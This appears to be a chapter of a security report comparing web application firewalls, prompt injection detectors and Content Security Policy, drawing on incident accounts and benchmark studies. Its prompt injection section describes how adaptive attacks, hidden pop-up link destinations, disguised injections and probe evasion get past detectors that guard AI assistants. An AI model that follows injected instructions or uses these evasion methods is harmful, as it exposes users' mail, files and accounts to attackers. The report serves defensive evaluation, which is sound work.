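A large test came in December 2025 with React2Shell, a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Part of React failed to check the type of data it received, according to sylvie, one of the two researchers who found the flaw. An attacker could use this to run code on a site's server without logging in. Meta, which maintains React, disclosed the flaw on 3 December. The discoverers' page, *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025), reports that a working public exploit began circulating about 30 hours later, so companies had little time to update.

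WAF vendors could move faster than that. Cloudflare's *WAF* (2025), a log of rule changes, records an emergency rule on 2 December against a flaw of this kind in "widely-used web frameworks". It doesn't name React, but the timing and description fit. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* describes rules that blocked attacks by default for free and paying customers. It lists additional rules against bypasses, which suggests the first rule wasn't enough.

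Vercel makes Next.js, a React-based framework that the flaw affected. CyberScoop reported that the company offered $50,000 for each new bypass of its own WAF. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (2025) says that 116 researchers took part and that the company updated the WAF 20 times in 48 hours as reports came in. CyberScoop counted 20 paid bypasses. mtlynch's forum post *The React2Shell Story and What Happened Next.js* quotes one of the flaw's discoverers, who put the number at 23. Either number is high, given that the filter had to stop attacks on only one flaw and Vercel knew exactly what that flaw was.

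Vercel says that its WAF blocked more than 6 million attempts to exploit React2Shell, including 2.3 million in one day. That number alone is weak evidence of how well the WAF worked, since it leaves out the attempts that succeeded. A second defense, on the servers behind the WAF, gave Vercel better evidence because it could detect what had got through. Based on that evidence, Vercel called the WAF "extraordinarily effective" against React2Shell. Vercel's Malte Ubl, posting as cramforce, called it "very effective".

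Neither phrase is a rate, and Vercel sells the WAF. Still, the method is sound, and other companies could use it to measure how well a first layer works under real attack by recording what reaches the second. Vercel's second layer also limited the damage from the bypasses. The head of Vercel wrote that customers were protected even if an attacker got past the WAF.

He also described making the WAF parse the protocol that carries React's data, which is close to the remedy that Akhavani and colleagues' results suggest. Hacktron's *react2shell vercel waf bypass*, an account by a team that earned $170,000 in the program, likewise attributes bypasses to differences between how the WAF and the systems behind it interpret a request. Vercel was unusually well placed to close these gaps because it develops Next.js, whereas a general WAF vendor has to keep up with many frameworks that other people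 write.

The attacks continued long after the first emergency. GreyNoise, a security company cited by CyberScoop, had counted 8.1 million attempts and was still seeing 300,000 to 400,000 a day after a peak in late December. This kind of defense also does not suit every flaw. In May 2026, Cloudflare told customers in *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) that a WAF could not block several newly disclosed flaws in the same software, and urged them to update.

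### An outage caused by a WAF change

Emergency changes to a WAF can also take down the sites it protects. This happened at Cloudflare on 5 December, two days after React2Shell was disclosed (Cloudflare, 2025). Its WAF held up to 128 kilobytes of each request's body in memory for inspection, but Next.js accepted up to 1 megabyte by default, so Cloudflare began raising its limit to match.

The company introduced that change gradually, but an internal tool for testing WAF rules couldn't handle the larger size. Engineers turned the tool off using a system that sends changes to every server within seconds, which triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. Sites that used Cloudflare's older software with its standard WAF rules began returning errors to nearly every visitor. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles, and the outage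 lasted about 25 minutes.

No attacker was involved. Cloudflare noted that a longer outage on 18 November had also begun with a change meant to protect customers, and it promised to release changes more gradually. It also planned, in some cases, to respond to a faulty configuration file by letting traffic through unscored instead of rejecting it. That would keep sites online, but without the WAF's protection until someone repaired the fault.

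Twenty-five minutes of errors may be worth accepting to avoid a wave of break-ins. But a buyer should count them as a drawback of the WAF, like false alarms, especially since one vendor's mistake can affect many unrelated sites at once.

### PHP2Shell

The next large emergency involved PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, the PHP project released fixes for two flaws together known as PHP2Shell. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that researchers had found several bugs in PHP in 2024 but didn't think anyone could exploit them. A team at the company Calif then used AI to help develop working attacks.

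Cloudflare (2026) had rules in place before the public announcement. The rules examined the site's responses as well as incoming requests, so they could stop exposed data from reaching an attacker even if the request got through. This early start may have been valuable. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had seen attackers probing for the flaws four days before the announcement, when most site owners didn't know they had anything to fix. Cloudflare's chief executive counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by the next day.

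WAF vendors themselves presented the rules as temporary. Fodor (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, advised site owners to use a WAF as a stopgap and then update their servers. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell Virtual Patching* (2026) gave the same advice and explained that owners may need to test their site with the new version of PHP, schedule maintenance, or wait for a hosting company before updating. A rule that blocks known attacks can help protect the site in the meantime, but CrowdSec still called the update essential.

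On 22 October, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said they had not seen a successful attack. Six days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries. The attacks compromised 24 firewalls and led to a breach of a network linked to the US government. Even so, Whittaker concluded at the end of the month that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks.

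It is hard to say how much credit WAFs deserve. Many owners updated quickly, and some Japanese banks and airlines took services offline. The flaws also seem to have been hard to exploit. The vice-president of Germany's cybersecurity agency said his agency had expected attackers to move much faster, although a researcher at the startup Tolmo said his team had built a working attack in less than a day. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. If the attacks were hard to carry out, a quiet month is weak evidence that any of the defenses worked.

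Vendors have continued to offer this kind of protection. On 19 November, *Virtual patches for Java4Shell, Ruby2Shell, and more* (Connolly, 2026) announced WAF rules against known attacks on several other widely used web tools.

### What a WAF has been shown to do

Good evidence shows that a WAF can block large numbers of known attacks. In the test with real traffic, ModSecurity's default rules caught more than 90% of unadapted SQL injection attacks at a 1% false positive rate. That is a useful reduction for a site that mostly faces untargeted automated attacks. A WAF gives much less protection against someone targeting that site, because attackers who adapted the text of an attack or its packaging got through often enough that the site would need another defense behind the WAF.

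The case for WAFs as emergency cover is also convincing, but less precise. Vendors had rules ready before or soon after disclosure, and Vercel could check its WAF against a second layer. Vendors counted blocked attempts, but nobody has measured how many break-ins the rules prevented in these cases. That would require comparing unpatched sites behind a WAF with similar unpatched sites that had none.

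In both emergencies, the rules were also needed only temporarily, because a fix for the flaw already existed or was about to appear. A vendor could keep updating its WAF rules for a few weeks while customers installed the fix. With prompt injection, there is no such fix to wait for, so detectors would have to keep up with attackers indefinitely.

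## Prompt injection detectors

A prompt injection detector can't always identify an attack from its wording, because a colleague and a thief may send identically worded emails asking the assistant to forward last quarter's sales figures. A WAF has an easier task, since SQL is unusual in a restaurant's booking form, while work email consists largely of requests.

### Four kinds of detector

A detector usually sits between the assistant's tools and its language model. When the assistant opens an email or looks up a calendar entry, ordinary software sends the text to the detector first. If the detector flags the text, the software either drops it or stops the task and asks a person.

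The simplest detectors use pattern rules, which look for words and phrases common in known attacks, much as the Core Rule Set does. These rules are fast and easy to inspect, but an attacker can evade them by rewording the request.

Most downloadable detectors are classifiers, which are small language models trained on labeled examples to score each new text. They usually receive only the incoming text, without the user's request, and can process only a limited amount at once. *Passing the Test You Trained On* tested fifteen detectors with limits of 512 to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). Most ignored anything past the limit, though a few split long text into pieces and checked each one.

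An operator can instead give a second, larger language model both the user's request and the incoming text, and ask whether the text is meant to make the assistant do something the user didn't ask for. This judge has more context than a classifier, but running a large model on everything the tools return adds cost and delay.

The last kind of detector examines the guarded model's internal state after the model reads the text and before it acts. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes one such method, TaskTracker, which compares that state before and after the model reads outside data. Another, Attention Tracker, measures whether the model's attention shifts from its original instructions to the injected ones.

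These methods can look very accurate. *DriftNet* (2026) cites probes that, on eight models, scored a random case with an injection higher than a random case without one more than 90% of the time. But probes need access to the model's internals, which a company usually lacks when it rents a model from another company over the internet. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) cites evidence that a probe can learn to recognize which dataset a text came from, and then do much worse on text from a new source.

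### "The Attacker Moves Second"

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published the broadest test of these defenses against adaptive attackers. The researchers, who came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, chose twelve defenses from four families:

- **Added instructions:** Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching (which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text) and RPO.
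- **Training:** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which train the model to resist attacks.
- **Detectors:** Protect AI, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's commercial product Model Armor.
- **Hidden checks:** Data Sentinel and MELON, which run a model on a task the attacker isn't supposed to know about and look for signs that the untrusted text has changed its behavior.

RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, and the other ten defend mainly against prompt injection.

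The researchers tested eight of the defenses on 80 pairs of user tasks and attack goals from AgentDojo. An automated attacker had up to 800 tries at each pair. After each try it saw how the assistant had responded, and when it faced a detector, it also saw the detector's score and verdict. The results for assistants based on Gemini 2.5 Pro were as follows:

| Defense | User tasks completed | Success of a stock attack | Success of adaptive attacks | Median tries to first success |
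|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

The eighth defense, MetaSecAlign, is itself a model, so it isn't in the table. Its developers reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the adaptive attacker reached 96%. On other benchmarks, adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, and in every case tested against StruQ. Data Sentinel's developers reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the attackers bypassed it every time.

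The first row of the table makes the detectors look worse than their adaptive results alone do. Prompt Guard and Model Armor hardly reduced the success of a well-known stock attack, the kind a detector should be best at stopping. PIGuard stopped that attack completely and more than tripled the number of tries an adaptive attacker needed. But with PIGuard in place, the assistant completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%, and a filter that blocks so much work will block some attacks by accident. Nasr and colleagues doubt that this resistance would last if an operator tuned such detectors to an acceptable false positive rate.

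The results also depended on the model. With GPT-5 Mini and no added defense, the stock attack never succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded 75% of the time. Adding Prompt Guard left the adaptive attack success rate at 75%, while PIGuard lowered it to 49%.

The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know which defense, if any, they faced. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated attacker tried. The automated attacker succeeded in 69% of them, and the best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

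The contest's rates per attempt are harder to interpret. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 9.3% of the time without Prompt Guard and 23.8% of the time with it. The detector probably did not help the attackers. The two versions were separate challenges, so they may have drawn people of different skill, or participants may have reused attacks that had worked in the other. The detailed results also list a 0.0% success rate against GPT-5 in one scenario, with and without a detector, which seems to conflict with the statement that participants beat every challenge. The contest's scoring may explain this, because it required the assistant to finish the user's task as well as the attacker's.

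A stranger who sends one email has far less information than these attackers had. But anyone can download Prompt Guard, PIGuard or Protect AI's detector and see the scores it gives, just as an attacker can practice on a private copy of ModSecurity. Model Armor can't be downloaded, so attackers would have to test against Google's service. The study left out defenses that commit the assistant to a plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks would certainly have failed in most of the chosen scenarios.

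### Pop-ups with hidden destinations

A detector may also miss an attack because the harmful part lies outside what it inspects. For their November 2026 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues made 360 attack pages from screenshots of ten real websites. Each page had an ordinary-looking pop-up, such as a request to sign in again, with a button that led to a malicious page or download. The button's destination was in the page's code but not on the screen. One of the two assistants they tested saw only screenshots, and the other also received a list of the page's buttons and links.

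Without a defense, the fixed attacks succeeded about 90% of the time against both assistants. Three detectors flagged none of the attack pages. WARD, a detector designed for web pages, lowered the success rate by less than three percentage points. Several defenses had reduced the success rate to nearly zero on an older set of pop-ups that openly stated the malicious request, so these defenses seem to have depended on seeing that request.

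Averaged over all the defenses, adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time. For most defenses, adapting the attacks made little difference because the fixed attacks already worked. It made a large difference for SnapGuard and DeAction, which checks each proposed action against the user's task. When DeAction protected the screenshot assistant, attacks succeeded 60.9% of the time before adaptation and 88.3% after. DeAction also raised false alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with the other assistant.

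Both assistants used a small open model with eight billion parameters, so the 90% starting point provides little information about the risk to a commercial product. The weakness may still be widespread, because pages adapted to this model also succeeded, on average, 84% to 95% of the time against two other models.

### The ceiling for pattern rules

Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, argues that checking input has a "structural ceiling" for subtle indirect injections, which resemble legitimate requests and contain no telltale phrases. The evidence, added in a July revision of the April paper, comes from a test of prompt-shield, a free detector that Munirathinam maintains. The test ran only the detector's pattern rules on 8,276 attacks from three public benchmarks.

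The rules caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions and about 99% of attempts to extract data. For subtle indirect injections, the paper reports a detection rate of 35% to 45%. That range is rough, since rates for individual groups of subtle attacks ran from 12% to 75%.

The result is good evidence about pattern rules, but the paper extends it to input detection in general, which it did not test. Trained classifiers can do much better on some of the same material. The rules caught 38.8% of a group of subtle attacks in InjecAgent, one of the three benchmarks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* inserted all of InjecAgent's attack instructions, both subtle and blunt, into simulated shop records. At a 1% false positive rate, a classifier from Horizon-Labs caught all 584 altered records, and another, Wolf Defender, caught 91%.

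Trained detectors, however, also miss some kinds of injection. On BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, PIGuard caught 93% of the injections that asked the model to do an unrelated, harmless task, but its developers had trained it on examples from the same benchmark. None of the other detectors tested caught more than 39%.

Munirathinam also tested two newer detectors that don't use pattern rules. One had a perfect score on a set of documents designed with that detector in mind, but caught none of the 30 attacks in a new set. The other caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none once the wording changed to avoid terms on its published list.

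### Independent tests of available products

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 safety filters from 17 developers. None of the three researchers works for a company that sells such filters. On two public collections of prompt injections, the commercial product Lakera Guard detected 95.6% of attacks with a false positive rate of 14.4%, while PIGuard detected 92.1% with a false positive rate of 0.3%. General-purpose models used as judges detected at most 69.2%, but the researchers had asked them to look for harmful requests, not injections.

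Lakera Guard's false positive rate was far higher on the jailbreak tests, where it flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. Many of these requests had the unusual wording or formatting of a jailbreak, so the detector seems to have reacted to style rather than content.

PIGuard's excellent result did not carry over to assistants. *Passing the Test You Trained On* replayed the correct steps for AgentDojo's tasks with no attack present, and ran the detectors on everything the simulated tools returned. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of these harmless outputs, including a one-line confirmation that the user's password had changed. An assistant that stopped whenever PIGuard flagged an output would have failed 59.8% of its tasks.

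The same test measured detection on AgentDojo, on customer service records from a benchmark called τ-bench, and on BIPIA. Seven of the detectors show how widely the results varied:

| Detector | AgentDojo tasks blocked by false alarms | Detection on AgentDojo | Detection on τ-bench | Detection on BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
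| Sheltron | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

The figures for blocked tasks use each detector's default cutoff, while the detection rates use a cutoff that gives a 1% false positive rate. All the attacks were static, so an adaptive attacker would do better.

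A detector's rank on one benchmark was a poor predictor of its rank on another. The form of the training text seems to explain much of this. PIGuard's developers trained it on complete BIPIA examples, and it did well on BIPIA. They also trained it on most of InjecAgent's attacks, but as short prompts. When InjecAgent's attacks appeared inside shop records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the ones it had trained on and 55.8% of the others. The Horizon-Labs training data available for checking contained none of the benchmarks' attacks but did contain instructions planted in documents and tool outputs.

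False alarms were more predictable. Detectors that often flagged harmless outputs on AgentDojo tended to do so on τ-bench as well. But a detector's false alarm rate on ordinary prose was a poor predictor of its rate on tool outputs. Protect AI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs.

*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested eleven detectors on contracts and found none usable. Some flagged nearly everything, others flagged almost nothing, and none was clearly better than a simple list of patterns. Horizon-Labs' detector was the best at telling an altered contract from the original, but it seemed to detect any edit rather than hostile edits specifically.

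### Likenesses to web application firewalls

Detectors and WAFs both catch fewer attacks when attackers adapt, and the loss looks larger for detectors. Adaptation raised the share of attacks that got past ModSecurity's default rules from 7% to 41% on real traffic, while adaptive attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested. The attackers in the detector tests had more freedom, because they could use any text that worked on the model, while the program that attacked ModSecurity could rewrite a query only in ways that kept its effect on the database. Real prompt injection attackers have that freedom too, so the difference probably reflects a real disadvantage of detectors.

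False alarms push operators of both web defenses and prompt injection detectors toward cutoffs that let more attacks through. At its default cutoff, PIGuard caught nearly three quarters of AgentDojo's injections but also flagged a fifth of its harmless outputs. With the cutoff set for 1% false alarms, it caught almost none of the injections. Shire and Kim trained three detectors and tried every possible cutoff, but none gave both good overall accuracy and a false alarm rate below 10% on real harmless prompts about security.

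Horizon-Labs' results on tool outputs show that this problem is not universal. A detector suited to the text it receives can combine a high detection rate with few false positives, much as a WAF works better once its owner has written exceptions for the site's normal traffic. Small adjustments can also help. Removing the field labels from AgentDojo's outputs cut PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% at its default cutoff without reducing detection, although PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

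The third similarity is the strongest. In both cases, the filter can interpret its input differently from the system behind it. WAFs miss some attacks because they divide a request into fields differently from the website's own software. A detector has the same kind of fault if it processes only the first 512 tokens, or if it receives only a screenshot when the assistant can follow the link behind a button. Designers can fix these cases by giving the detector everything the assistant receives.

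Some mismatches have no such fix. Red Hat points out that a filter has to be fast, so it usually runs on a less capable model than the one it protects, and attackers can disguise an injection so that only the more capable model can decode it. With a WAF, software can rewrite a request in a standard form before anything inspects it, but no standard form of English would let a small model decode everything that a large one can.

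Detectors that read the guarded model's internal state avoid this mismatch, because they observe how that model has interpreted the text. Attackers may still be able to adapt to them. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* cites research showing that an attacker who knows about a probe can write text that keeps the model's internal state looking harmless to it.

### Do the differences help?

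Developers can retrain a detector when new attacks appear. WAFs can also learn from examples. After retraining, ModSecurity's rules caught at least 80% of newly adapted attacks, and the false alarm rate stayed at 1%.

Detectors have not matched that result. Zhang and colleagues retrained WARD on their attack pages, which cut the success rate of the fixed attacks from about 90% to zero. But the retrained version flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups with one assistant and 76.7% with the other, up from 1.1% for both. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. Shire and Kim tried to prevent this kind of mistake by also training a detector on harmless prompts that resembled attacks. False alarms nearly disappeared on similar prompts written for the test but remained common on prompts from public sources.

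More training data doesn't necessarily help. The retrained classifier in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) caught 533 of 811 attacks, and in repeated runs every attack it missed was of a type absent from its training data. Training on a quarter of the examples gave about the same accuracy as training on all of them. Retraining may therefore work well against known types of attack but do little against new ones.

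A second possible advantage is that a detector can be as capable as the model it guards. MELON tests this directly by running the guarded model a second time as the check. Adaptive attacks against it still succeeded 89% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Waibl and colleagues' jailbreak tests, newer or larger models from the same family usually raised fewer false alarms but rarely caught more attacks. Reducing false alarms is still worthwhile because they are a large part of a detector's drawbacks, but an operator would have to pay for a second capable model to read all the incoming text.

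Context should also help a judge, because a request to forward sales figures is suspicious only if the user wanted something else. Two judges with seven and eight billion parameters were given the user's request and caught 54% to 78% of attacks on AgentDojo and τ-bench at a 1% false positive rate. That is better than many classifiers but worse than Horizon-Labs' detector. Both judges were small models using a single set of instructions, so a stronger judge could do better against fixed attacks.

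The lack of a formal grammar makes prompt injections harder to detect. A database runs an injection only if it is valid SQL, so the attack has to contain something a filter can look for. Software can also reject a web request that breaks the official format, but an injection in an email doesn't have to break any format. Many of the successful attacks that Nasr and colleagues collected contained no obviously harmful content or open instruction to ignore the user. A detector strict enough to stop them would also block a lot of ordinary email.

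### When to rely on a detector

A well-matched detector is worth using against attackers who send the same known text to many people. Even pattern rules catch most blunt attacks, and the best classifiers caught more than 80% of stock injections in tool outputs with very few false alarms. A detector can also slow down an attacker focused on a particular target, although a few dozen extra tries is a small obstacle if the attack is automated.

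Buyers can measure a detector's false alarms by running it on their own assistant's past tool outputs and counting the tasks it would have stopped. This test requires no attacks and is more informative than a vendor's false positive rate on ordinary prose. The share of attacks the detector will catch is harder to predict, so buyers should ask what kind of text the developer trained it on and whether any of that text came from the benchmark cited in its advertising.

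A clean result from a detector is weak evidence that a message is safe. If an email assistant can send mail or open private files only after the detector clears a message, an attacker who gets past the detector gains those powers too. The assistant should have only the permissions its owner could accept if the detector missed an attack.

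## Content Security Policy and what deployed policies stopped

Content Security Policy (CSP) lets a site's owner set conditions that a script must meet before the browser will run it. The browser therefore doesn't have to recognize an attack from its text, as a WAF or a detector does.

Suppose the photo-sharing site described earlier fails to escape an album name that contains an attacker's code. If the site's policy restricts scripts, the browser by default refuses to run inline scripts, which are written directly into the page, and loads script files only from permitted sources. The attacker's code is still in the page, but the browser doesn't run it.

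CSP doesn't repair the XSS flaw, and an attacker may still do some harm without a script, for example by changing the page's appearance to trick the user into typing a password. A policy can also limit images, forms and other parts of a page. But *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) explains that a script that runs can get around those limits. Nearly all of CSP's value against XSS therefore depends on its rules for scripts.

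### Allowlists and nonces

In the original design, the policy contains an allowlist of domains that may supply scripts. The photo-sharing site might list its own domain and those of two companies, one that provides maps and one that counts visitors. Its developers also have to move their inline scripts into separate files, since the browser can't tell those scripts from an attacker's. This is a lot of work on an old site with hundreds of page templates, so the standard includes a keyword, unsafe-inline, that permits inline scripts again. The keyword lets the site work as before, but it also allows an attacker's inline scripts to run.

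The second design marks each of the site's own scripts with a nonce, a token the site generates for each page. The attacker chose the album name before the site generated the nonce, so the name can't contain it. Developers can keep their inline scripts if they add the nonce to them, but they still have to rewrite some older patterns, such as code attached directly to a button.

Nonces were hard to adopt because many scripts load other scripts, which don't carry the nonce. Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed a keyword, strict-dynamic, to solve this. It lets a script with the right nonce load further scripts without one, and the browser ignores any allowlist of domains in the same policy. This makes nonces much easier to adopt, but the site's security then also depends on what its trusted scripts load.

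### How an allowed domain can defeat the policy

The owner of the photo-sharing site wants one file from the map company, but the allowlist permits every script on the company's domain. If anything else on that domain lets an attacker influence what the browser runs, the attacker can refer to it in the injected text, and the browser will load it as a permitted script.

Weichselbaum and colleagues describe three ways this can happen. Some services reply with a script that includes text the requester chose. Some domains host programming libraries that treat parts of the page as instructions, and an attacker can load such a library even if the site never uses it. Browsers are also lenient about what counts as a script, so an uploaded file or an error message that repeats part of a request may run too.

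None of these features endangers the map company, which may not even know that the photo-sharing site has listed its domain, so the company has little reason to remove them. Listing a particular folder instead of the whole domain doesn't reliably help, because browsers stop checking the folder after a redirect to protect users' privacy. An allowlist can fail even when every company on it is careful. *Complex Security Policy*, a study of CSP on 10,000 popular sites, found that attackers could exploit listed domains that had expired or that site owners had misspelled.

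### The first adopters

For *Why Is CSP Failing?* (2014), Weissbacher, Lauinger and Robertson visited the front pages of the million most popular websites every week for 16 months, starting in December 2012. They report that by late March 2014, 815 sites enforced a policy and 35 used report-only mode. Of the 815 enforced policies, 739 (91%) permitted inline scripts, including 11 of the 13 on the 10,000 most popular sites.

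Many of these owners had probably never written a policy. The researchers traced 417 sites to phpMyAdmin, a database management tool that came with a policy permitting inline scripts. Another 170 ran the file-storage program ownCloud, which also came with a default policy. The 91% is therefore better evidence of exposure than of how well people write policies.

Among the 10,000 most popular sites, only that of the Norwegian financial company DNB moved from report-only mode to enforcement during the study. DNB collected reports for eight months, then enforced a policy that listed 74 sources and permitted inline scripts. Weissbacher and colleagues concluded that this policy offered little benefit over having none. The reports would have shown DNB which scripts its pages used, but DNB would still have had to rewrite those pages to remove inline scripts.

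### Google's survey of 26,011 policies

In 2014, CSP was new enough that early mistakes could explain the poor results. Two years later, Weichselbaum and colleagues at Google searched about 106 billion pages in the company's index and found much the same problem on a far larger scale. Their abstract reports policies on 1,680,867 hosts (separate names, such as those for a site's shop or help pages). The results section gives 1,664,019, or 0.16% of the hosts in the index.

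About a million of these hosts belonged to just five e-commerce applications that used a few policies between them. The researchers therefore counted each distinct policy once, which left 26,011. A program checked each one for four faults:

- It permitted inline scripts without a nonce.
- It permitted scripts from any host.
- It did not restrict plug-ins such as Flash, which could run scripts of their own.
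- It listed a domain with a known unsafe endpoint, meaning an address that served content an attacker could use to run code.

The researchers report the results for three groups, each contained in the one above it:

| Policies | Number | Bypassable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All distinct policies | 26,011 | 24,637 | 94.72% |
| Enforced policies with rules against XSS | 22,425 | 21,232 | 94.68% |
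| Strict policies | 2,437 | 1,244 | 51.05% |

The 94.72% figure includes policies in report-only mode and policies that served other purposes, such as preventing other sites from displaying a page inside their own. The 94.68% figure excludes them, so it is the better measure of how often attempts at XSS protection failed.

The paper also states that 90.63% of policies had settings that completely disabled XSS protection. This figure is the share of all 26,011 policies that fell outside the strict group, so it also includes the 3,586 that were not enforced or not aimed at XSS. Without those, the share is 89.1%.

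The remaining owners had avoided the obvious mistakes, but the program still found a way past at least 1,244 of their strict policies, or 51.05%. Of these, 1,015 (41.65% of all the strict policies) listed an unsafe domain, which was enough on its own to defeat the policy. Some of the others failed only because they left out the rule for plug-ins, a fault that matters less now that browsers have dropped Flash.

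Unsafe endpoints were hard to avoid because 14 of the 15 domains that policies most often allowed for scripts had them. An attacker could use the endpoints on two of those 14 only if the policy also let scripts run text as code, which about four fifths of policies did. Short lists were fairly safe, but the median policy listed 12 hosts, and the program could bypass 94.8% of policies with lists of that length.

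Unsafe endpoints on ten domains were enough to bypass 68% of all the policies. Removing those endpoints would have helped little, because attackers could still have bypassed 66% through other allowed domains.

Of the hosts that used CSP, 99.34% gained no protection against XSS, an even worse result than the count by policy. Shops on a large e-commerce platform share its policy, so a count by host can include one weak policy hundreds of thousands of times.

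These figures come from a survey of settings, not from attacks on the sites. The true share of bypassable policies could be higher, because the program looked for only some kinds of unsafe endpoint. It could also be lower, because the researchers counted some limited bypasses as complete ones. Of the endpoints that copied text from a request, 61% let an attacker call only functions that already existed in the page. Weichselbaum and colleagues consider this equally harmful in practice, though on a simple page those functions may not do much.

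Google itself had struggled with allowlists. In February 2015, it introduced one for Google Maps Activities, an application with 4 million monthly users, and had to make five major changes to it that year to keep the application working. The list grew to 15 long addresses and still included an unsafe endpoint. Google then switched to nonces with strict-dynamic, which required no rewriting because the application's scripts already carried nonces. By the time of the paper, the team had not needed to change the policy again.

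### Attacks that nonces stopped at Google

A policy that needs no maintenance is convenient, but that doesn't show that it stops attacks. Google later published a small amount of outcome data. Weichselbaum and Spagnuolo (2019), in *CSP*, a conference presentation, went through the XSS flaws that outsiders had reported to the company in 2018 and counted how many its nonce-based policies had made unusable:

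| Google domains | Reported XSS flaws | On pages with a strict policy | Blocked by the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 69 | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Very sensitive | 11 | 9 | 7 (78%) |

This is stronger evidence than a survey of settings because every case involved a real flaw that had got past Google's other defenses, so CSP was acting as a backup layer. But the numbers are small, the presenters had helped create the design they were promoting, and Google had an unusually capable security team to deploy it.

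The share blocked also depends on which flaws are counted. On the sensitive domains, strict policies stopped 12 of the 20 flaws on pages they covered (60%), but only 17% of all 69 flaws, because the other 49 were on pages without a strict policy. For Google's users, extending the policy to more pages might have prevented more harm than improving it where it already existed.

### Policies in use today

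Many more sites now send a policy. The *Security* chapter of the 2025 Web Almanac, a yearly survey of the web, found CSP on 21.9% of sites, up from 18.5% the year before. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* counted 170,057 policies among the 819,002 sites that responded to its crawl in June 2026. *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, by the company's founder (Helme, 2026), covers the same crawl and reports that only 1,365 sites had a policy in August 2015.

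Report URI sells CSP monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in showing that many policies need work. CentralCSP's *State of the Web 2026* (2026), a survey from another vendor, provides a useful check. It found CSP on 22.0% of 521,442 domains in August. The surveys agree closely on how many sites have a policy but differ widely on what the policies contain:

| Survey | Policies counted | unsafe-inline | Nonce | strict-dynamic |
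|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Almanac, 2025 | Those with a rule for scripts | 92% | About 20% | About 10% |
| Report URI, June 2026 | All | 46.8% | 24.7% | 1.6% |
| CentralCSP, August 2026 | All | 37.1% | 5.4% | 2.7% |

Browsers ignore unsafe-inline when the policy also contains a nonce, so the 46.8% in the second row overstates the share of policies that fail to stop injected scripts. Weichselbaum and Spagnuolo recommend including both so that a site still works in old browsers that don't support nonces. If every policy with a nonce in Report URI's crawl also contained unsafe-inline, the keyword would have an effect in only 22.1% of policies.

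According to Web Almanac, 92% of policies with a rule for scripts contain unsafe-inline and 20% contain a nonce, so at least 12% contain both. Between 72% and 80% of these policies therefore have unsafe-inline without a nonce to cancel it, which is still poor but somewhat better than 92%.

The 46.8% also leaves out another weakness. A policy without unsafe-inline may have no rules for scripts at all. Web Almanac found that most sites use CSP to move visitors onto encrypted connections or to control which other sites can display their pages. Such a policy may work as intended and still give no protection against XSS. This explains much of the gap between the first row of the table and the other two.

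The more than fourfold difference in nonce use is harder to explain. Report URI crawled a list of the most popular sites, while CentralCSP scanned its own collection of domains, which it doesn't present as a ranked sample. Popular sites use nonces more often, but that may not account for all of the difference. Both companies also miss policies that a site sends only on pages they didn't scan, such as its payment form.

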